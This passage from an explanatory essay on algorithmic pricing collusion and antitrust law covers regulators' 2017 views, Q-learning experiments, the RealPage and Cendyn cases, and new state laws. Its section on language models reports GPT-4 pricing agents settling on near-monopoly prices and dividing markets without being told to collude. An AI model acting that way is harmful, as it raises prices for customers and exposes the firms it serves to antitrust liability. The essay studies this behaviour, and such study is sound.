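Ohlhausen illustrated her case with three petrol stations in a desert town in 1970. Every Monday, one owner climbs a ladder at 6 am to raise his posted price by five cents, then lowers it at 10 am. Eventually the others may follow, and the higher price may stick. This is lawful parallel pricing, and Ohlhausen saw no sensible remedy for it. The owners could coordinate more easily if they used binoculars to read one another's signs, but nobody would ban binoculars.

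For software shared by competitors, she suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob can't lawfully collect confidential pricing strategies from every firm in a market and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either. Judges later reasoned in much the same way, according to Wilson Sonsini's *What About Bob?*

The test works well for a common supplier but is less reassuring about separate programs that learn not to undercut one another. Bob would be acting lawfully if he watched the market and learned not to undercut his rivals, so under the test the algorithm would be too. This was the outcome that worried McSweeny. Ohlhausen mentioned that some algorithms become more accurate over time, but didn't consider whether they might learn to collude.

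She was also less worried about detection. Cartels have always been hard to find, she said, and the Justice Department's leniency programme encourages members to confess before their partners do. The programme had helped to produce about $11 billion in fines since 1997, though it depends on someone having a crime to confess.

McSweeny was clearly more worried than Ohlhausen, but their remedies in May were similar. Ohlhausen said that the binoculars would become "part of the calculus" in future mergers, and that agencies might have to change how they investigate, as they had when firms moved from paper to email. They differed more over Section 5, which McSweeny didn't raise in the Oxford speech.

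The joint note that the Justice Department and the FTC sent to the OECD on 26 May was closer to Ohlhausen's position. The agencies wrote that faster price changes did not change the basic principles of competition, and that algorithmic price discrimination was unlikely to raise competition concerns if the program used no data about competitors. The law firm Holland & Knight (2017) took the note as confirmation that the agencies considered existing principles sufficient.

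McSweeny went further than the agencies on artificial intelligence, since she wanted research into the scenarios that they called too speculative in their note. Her position on mergers was closer to theirs than a footnote in the note suggests. In that footnote, the agencies put the implications of algorithms for merger analysis outside the paper's scope, but in the main text they said that merger control was still the normal way to deal with interdependent pricing. McSweeny accepted that and added that the agencies might have to use it more aggressively.

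### Comparison with the European debate

The table sets the 2017 positions side by side.

| | Mechanism | Urgency | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| McSweeny | Software helps cartels or lets firms coordinate without one | Largely theoretical, but worth studying now | Research, technologists, perhaps tougher merger review; from October, Section 5 |
| Ezrachi and Stucke | Programs match discounts at once or learn not to undercut | Immediate in some concentrated markets | Simulated markets, slower price changes, hidden prices |
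| Vestager | People use software to run cartels | Real for cartels; machine collusion "still science fiction" | Higher fines, compliance by design |
| OECD secretariat | Software monitors, signals or learns | Uncertain, with no evidence on actual prices | Market studies, closer merger review, caution about regulation |
| US agencies | Software carries out an agreement | Real for cartels; AI "too speculative" | Existing law |
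| Ohlhausen | Software carries or conceals an agreement | Familiar; some fears "a bit alarmist" | Existing law, leniency, merger review |

McSweeny took much of her diagnosis from Ezrachi and Stucke but treated the problem as less urgent. Stucke told Lynch that algorithmic collusion was "an immediate concern", and that there might be no antitrust fix for it. In the Oxford speech McSweeny adopted none of their newer remedies, such as the collusion incubator or limits on how often prices could change. She also did not propose changing the legal concept of agreement, a question that Capobianco, Gonzaga and Nyeső raised in the OECD secretariat's background paper.

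The remedies she proposed in May were therefore conventional. Section 5 is harder to classify because, although the statute was a century old, the FTC had mostly stopped using it this way. Mazumdar notes that Ezrachi and Stucke themselves recommended it in a 2020 article.

McSweeny differed from Vestager partly in tone. Neither thought that autonomous collusion was an established problem, but McSweeny wanted research on it straight away. She later wrote in *Antitrust enforcers need reinforcements to keep pace with algorithms* that algorithmic price fixing "isn't science fiction". Her example was the poster cartel, which Vestager also took seriously, although McSweeny's phrase seemed to contradict her.

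Vestager and McSweeny differed more over who should prevent collusion. Vestager told firms to build software that wouldn't collude, while McSweeny gave the tasks to researchers and enforcers and proposed no design duty for firms. McSweeny's approach fit American practice, since the agencies were reluctant to second-guess product design without evidence of collusion, as Competition Policy International (2017) observed. Vestager's duty was also limited, because the Commission still needed some contact between competitors before it could act. In May 2017, neither official would have been likely to act against a firm whose program had learned by itself to keep prices high.

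## Experiments, court cases and new laws, 2018–2026

In 2017, McSweeny asked whether more autonomous programs tended to reach collusive outcomes without being instructed to. The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues gave the best-known early answer in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their simulations, simple self-learning programs kept prices well above the competitive level.

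### Calvano's pricing experiment

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the long-run profit it expects from each possible price in each situation. Two programs sold similar products. Each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 225 possible situations and 3,375 entries in each table. The programs experimented with random prices a great deal at first and less as time went on. After each round, a program corrected one entry:

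new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ, which was 0.95, sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The last term lets the program learn that a price cut that raises profit now may reduce it later. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

The researchers scored each outcome from 0 per cent, for competitive profits, to 100 per cent, for monopoly profits. The programs typically scored between 70 and 90 per cent. If two poster sellers would each earn $100 a day by competing and $150 by colluding, a score of 85 per cent would mean that each earned $142.50 a day.

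To find out what held prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then raised their prices back to the old level over several rounds. The first program usually lost more from the cut than it gained. The programs were colluding tacitly, through reward and punishment, which is more worrying than high prices alone.

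But the programs learned slowly. In a typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take 24 years at one price change every 15 minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulated competitors might not behave like the real ones. Competitors may also be able to exploit such programs, another practical barrier mentioned in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

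The simulated market was also very simple, with stable demand and usually two sellers. The score fell from 85 per cent with two sellers to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four, a smaller drop than the old maxim about four firms would suggest. However, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most later experiments still cover only two sellers.

Pricing programs can learn to collude unprompted, but whether they do depends partly on their design. Some learn only from the prices they charge, while others also work out what they would have earned at other prices. If a program of the second kind charges $10 and calculates that $9 would have doubled its sales, it soon learns to undercut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* cites research in which this difference determined whether prices ended up competitive.

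### Language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, largely answer the objection about learning time because they are already trained. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested two pricing agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a market like Calvano's. In each of 300 rounds, each agent received an instruction to maximise long-run profit, a record of recent prices and sales, and its own earlier notes. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level.

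Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, one of which added a reminder that a lower price than the competitor's usually brings more sales. Prices were close to the monopoly level without the reminder and lower with it, though still above the competitive level. The agents that charged more also wrote more about avoiding price wars. Neither version mentioned collusion, so a manager could get high prices from an innocent-looking instruction without intending to.

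Agents can also avoid competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the agents chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the market between themselves. Human competitors would be breaking the law if they agreed to do this, for example by having one sell posters and the other frames.

Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, wrote that both Q-learning programs and language models "consistently" learn to charge high prices. This is slightly too strong for Q-learning, because the results depend heavily on the design. Language models are sensitive to a single sentence of instructions, so it is hard to predict what an actual firm's agent would do. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the exact prices it set are weak evidence of what current models would charge.

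### High prices without punishment

Programs can also reach high prices by mistake. Suppose two sellers each sell 50 posters a day at $10, and each poster costs them $7. If only one seller raises its price to $11, its sales fall to 30 and its profit falls from $150 to $120. If both happen to raise their prices to $11 on the same day, each sells 45 and makes a profit of $180. A program that doesn't account for the competitor's price will attribute the whole gain to its own increase and may raise its price again.

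*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that such simple software can systematically produce high prices "without any punishment logic or learned threats". The effect doesn't require the sellers' programs to be exactly synchronised, as they are in the example. Customers pay more whether the high prices come from threats or from bad statistics, but in the second case a court would find nothing like a conspiracy.

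A faster program can also raise prices, even without a mistake or collusion. If Seller A updates its price every hour and Seller B only once a week, B knows that A will quickly undercut any discount, so B has little reason to offer one. MacKay and Weinstein argued in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) that antitrust law can't solve this problem, because one firm can cause it alone. McSweeny did not raise this problem in her Oxford speech.

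### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Assad, Clark and colleagues, provides the best evidence from a real market. It examines German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to competitors. Local conditions that affect margins might also lead a station to adopt the software, so they used adoption across each station's brand to help separate cause from effect.

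"Algorithmic Pricing and Competition", a 2020 working paper by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu, examined the adoption of pricing software by German petrol stations. Adoption raised margins by about 9 per cent on average, but not at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

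The German results bear on McSweeny's doubt about the Danish company OK, whose higher margins might have come from price discrimination. A station with no local competitor should be able to discriminate at least as well as one with a competitor nearby. If the German software had worked mainly by charging more to drivers who don't shop around, local monopolies and stations that adopted it alone should have gained too. Weaker competition fits the pattern much better. Price discrimination may still have played a part in Denmark, where nobody made the same comparison.

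Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. The programs may have needed that long to learn not to undercut each other, though the owners may also have been adjusting the settings. The researchers didn't know which supplier each station used. If two neighbours had bought from the same supplier, the higher margins could have come from shared software rather than from separate programs learning to collude.

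*Who Leads and Who Collects* reports that a 2022 study by Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Some programs periodically raised their prices, apparently to get competitors' programs to do the same, much like the signalling the OECD described in 2017.

Miklós-Thal and Tucker, in *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), argued that fears of algorithmic collusion "may be overblown", given the algorithms firms commonly use. One of their reasons is that a program that predicts demand better also shows a firm when undercutting its rivals would be most profitable. This is a good reason not to generalise from petrol, but it doesn't explain away the German result.

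### RealPage and shared rental software

The major American cases have concerned competitors that use the same supplier. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023 tenants filed class actions against it and about 50 large landlords, accusing them of colluding to raise rents. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes a RealPage executive who was asked what part the software had played in rising rents and answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly". The remark is weak evidence about rents, because a company selling such software has a reason to boast, but it helped the plaintiffs.

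The tenants had to show an agreement among the landlords as well as between each landlord and RealPage. They relied on *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 Supreme Court case. In that case, a cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, telling each that the others were receiving it and asking them all to impose the same restrictions. The distributors did so, and the Court held that accepting such an invitation could amount to a conspiracy without any earlier agreement.

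In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let the main case against RealPage proceed. According to *Competitive Implications of Pricing Algorithms Under the United States Antitrust Laws* (Sutton, Donahue and colleagues, 2024), he was most persuaded by the point that each landlord gave RealPage its confidential data knowing that its competitors would have to do the same. But he declined to treat the scheme as automatically illegal price fixing, so the tenants would have had to prove that it harmed competition. A year later, in a similar case against another supplier, Yardi, a judge in Seattle did treat the scheme as automatically illegal.

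No jury decided the Tennessee case. On 15 October 2026 the court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026).

The Justice Department sued RealPage separately in North Carolina in August 2024 and filed a proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents. It could still train its software on non-public data from competitors if it was at least 12 months old, and it had to redesign features that discouraged landlords from cutting rents. In *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, Fenwick expects these limits on the age and geographic detail of the data to guide the department's view of other pricing tools. The terms partly answer the old objection that a court can't tell competitors to ignore one another's prices, because it can at least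 tell their software supplier which data to leave out.

In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*, Fisher (2026) called RealPage, as the complaint describes it, "an algorithmic cartel manager". Landlords could reject RealPage's recommendations, but the complaint alleged that the company made this slow and difficult and encouraged them to accept recommendations automatically.

Nine states continued the North Carolina case. RealPage argued that the federal settlement had left nothing to decide, which the states disputed (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). Around the end of September 2026, the court refused to dismiss their claims (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026). One of the landlords, LivCor, had already settled with the states for $7 million and promised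 to stop using other landlords' non-public data. The District of Columbia has its own case, but a judge cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

### Las Vegas hotels

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests in Las Vegas accused hotels on the Strip of inflating room prices by using the same company's software. A district judge dismissed their first complaint in October 2023. Sutton and colleagues explain that the guests hadn't plausibly shown that the hotels had agreed to use the same algorithm or had to accept the prices it recommended.

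The Ninth Circuit upheld the final dismissal on 15 August 2025. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* notes that the court was the first federal appeals court to rule on such a claim. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in 2026. The guests had dropped their hub-and-spoke claim, so they argued only that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. The court held that ordinary software licences did not. Sethi reads the ruling more broadly than the appeal warrants, as meaning that competitors who subscribe to the same pricing service are engaged only in conscious parallelism.

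The crucial difference from RealPage was that the hotels did not pool confidential information through Cendyn's software to price one another's rooms. This roughly matches the distinction that the American agencies drew in 2017 between joining a common scheme and merely buying the same program.

The Justice Department has kept pressing for a broader rule. In a case about MultiPlan, a company that helps health insurers decide what to pay doctors, the department argued that competitors who use a common algorithm can count as acting together even if they don't always use it in the same way, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Warns of Potential Antitrust Risks With Pricing Algorithms* (2025). Steptoe's *DOJ Doubles Down on Algorithmic Collusion* reports that Roger Alford, a senior official in the new administration, endorsed the Biden administration's actions in June 2025 and called algorithmic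 price fixing a high priority.

The economist Joseph Harrington devised a test that could help show in these cases whether firms coordinated their adoption of a supplier's algorithm. If they did, their average price should rise with the number of adopters, but if they adopted it independently, the price shouldn't depend on that number (Harrington 2024). Ezrachi and Stucke (2024), in *The Role of Secondary Algorithmic Tacit Collusion in Achieving Market Alignment*, warned that prices could also align when competitors use algorithms from different suppliers.

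### The California and New York laws

California was one of two states that changed their laws in October 2025. Its AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers a "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to contain facts that tend to rule out independent action.

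New York's law, S. 7882, applies only to residential rents. It targets software that combines data from several landlords and recommends rents to them. Unlike the federal settlement, it makes no exception for public data. RealPage sued to block the law, as it had a similar ordinance in Berkeley, California (LexBlog).

A second New York law from 2025 requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. This requirement addresses McSweeny's concern about price discrimination, but the practice remains legal.

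### Separate programs and Section 5

California's definition wouldn't cover two petrol stations whose separate programs had each learned not to undercut the other. Fisher found no consensus on whether existing antitrust law could apply to such a case, and no American court has settled the question.

The closest test so far concerns Amazon, which the FTC accused of using an algorithm called Project Nessie to find products whose prices other shops would raise if Amazon did. According to the FTC, Amazon then raised its own price and kept it high if the others followed. This resembles Ohlhausen's example of the petrol station owner on his ladder, except that the software could predict whether competitors would follow.

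The FTC sued Amazon over Nessie under Section 5, as McSweeny and O'Dea had suggested in 2017 for such cases. In September 2024 a judge let the claim proceed. According to Sethi, however, the judge treated Nessie as the conduct of a single firm, so the FTC also had to show anticompetitive intent. Intent may be possible to prove when people design a program to lead prices upwards, but it would be much harder to prove if the program had learned to do so by itself.

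Sethi argues that the Sherman Act already applies to tacit collusion by software, and that software removes the usual difficulties of proof and remedy. He says an expert can read a simple program's rules, and a court can test a self-learning program in a simulated market, much like Ezrachi and Stucke's proposed collusion incubator, to see whether it rewards high prices and punishes low ones. The court could then ban the offending feature. But no court has adopted this theory, and a program that behaves well in a simulation may behave differently against real competitors.

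Another approach, which *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes to Hartline and colleagues, compares what a seller earned with what it could have earned at another price. If two poster sellers each charge $10 and earn $150 a day, but one could have earned $200 by charging $9 while the other stayed at $10, that seller has a "regret" of $50. If both charge $9 and each earns $100, neither has any regret, since a seller who charged $10 would have sold nothing. High regret over a long period would suggest that a seller was passing up chances to compete.

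An authority could run this test on sales records without understanding the program, and the test would catch high prices that came from statistical mistakes. But a law based on it would in effect require firms to undercut their competitors whenever that was profitable in the short run. The American agencies thought a similar kind of order unworkable in 2017.

### Merger and cooperation guidelines

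McSweeny's main proposal in 2017 was a tougher approach to coordinated effects in merger review. The US Merger Guidelines of December 2023 moved partly in that direction. They list pricing algorithms among the tools that make competitors' behaviour easier to observe, and treat easy observation as a sign that a market is vulnerable to coordination.

The same guidelines also made a more general change that probably matters more, lowering the level of concentration above which the agencies presume a merger is harmful. The agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. If two of six equal sellers merge, the total rises from 1,667 to 2,222. Under the 2010 guidelines, the agencies presumed harm only above 2,500, but under the 2023 guidelines they do so above 1,800 if the merger adds more than 100. They can therefore presume that this merger is harmful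 whether or not the sellers use algorithms. Iacobucci (2024) describes two possible responses to algorithmic pricing, which are to control market structure in this way or to ban certain algorithms.

The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors, stayed closer to Vestager's position. They treat an algorithm, like an employee, as under the control of the firm that uses it, and warn that competitors may exchange information through a shared pricing tool. They don't make it illegal for a firm's own program to respond to public prices. Enforcement remained limited outside the United States, according to Paul Weiss's October 2025 memo *Algorithmic Pricing and Antitrust Risk*.

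### McSweeny in private practice

McSweeny became a partner at the law firm Covington in September 2018 (Covington 2018). In her November essay for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, she still worried that programs might move towards higher prices on their own and that existing law might not reach them. But she wrote that "it doesn't necessarily follow that pricing algorithms will collude".

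She now argued, much as the European Commission had in 2017, that truly personalised prices would make collusion unlikely, because cartel members couldn't easily see who was cheating. Later work shows how competition can weaken without anyone having to detect cheating. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) models firms whose algorithms make similar predictions about each customer, and finds that customers do worse as the predictions become more alike. If two sellers use different programs to estimate what Hannah will pay for a poster, one may guess too high while the other offers her a bargain. If they use the same program, both make the same mistake and she has nowhere cheaper to go.

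In the essay, McSweeny mainly asked for technical staff. The FTC's technology research office was part of its consumer protection bureau, and she wanted an independent office or even a Bureau of Technology that would also support competition cases. The FTC created a separate Office of Technology in February 2023.

Her later writing on the subject was mostly for companies and their lawyers. In 2023 she was one of ten Covington lawyers who wrote *U.S. Antitrust Agencies Propose Major Changes to Merger Guidelines*, an alert about the draft guidelines. In February 2024 she and three colleagues published *Competition & Collusion in a World of Algorithmic Pricing*, subtitled "Antitrust Risks & Enforcement Trends". Its abstract first notes that courts have long judged pricing algorithms by conventional antitrust principles, then turns to the growing power of AI. In 2017 she had put more weight on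 whether those principles would be enough.
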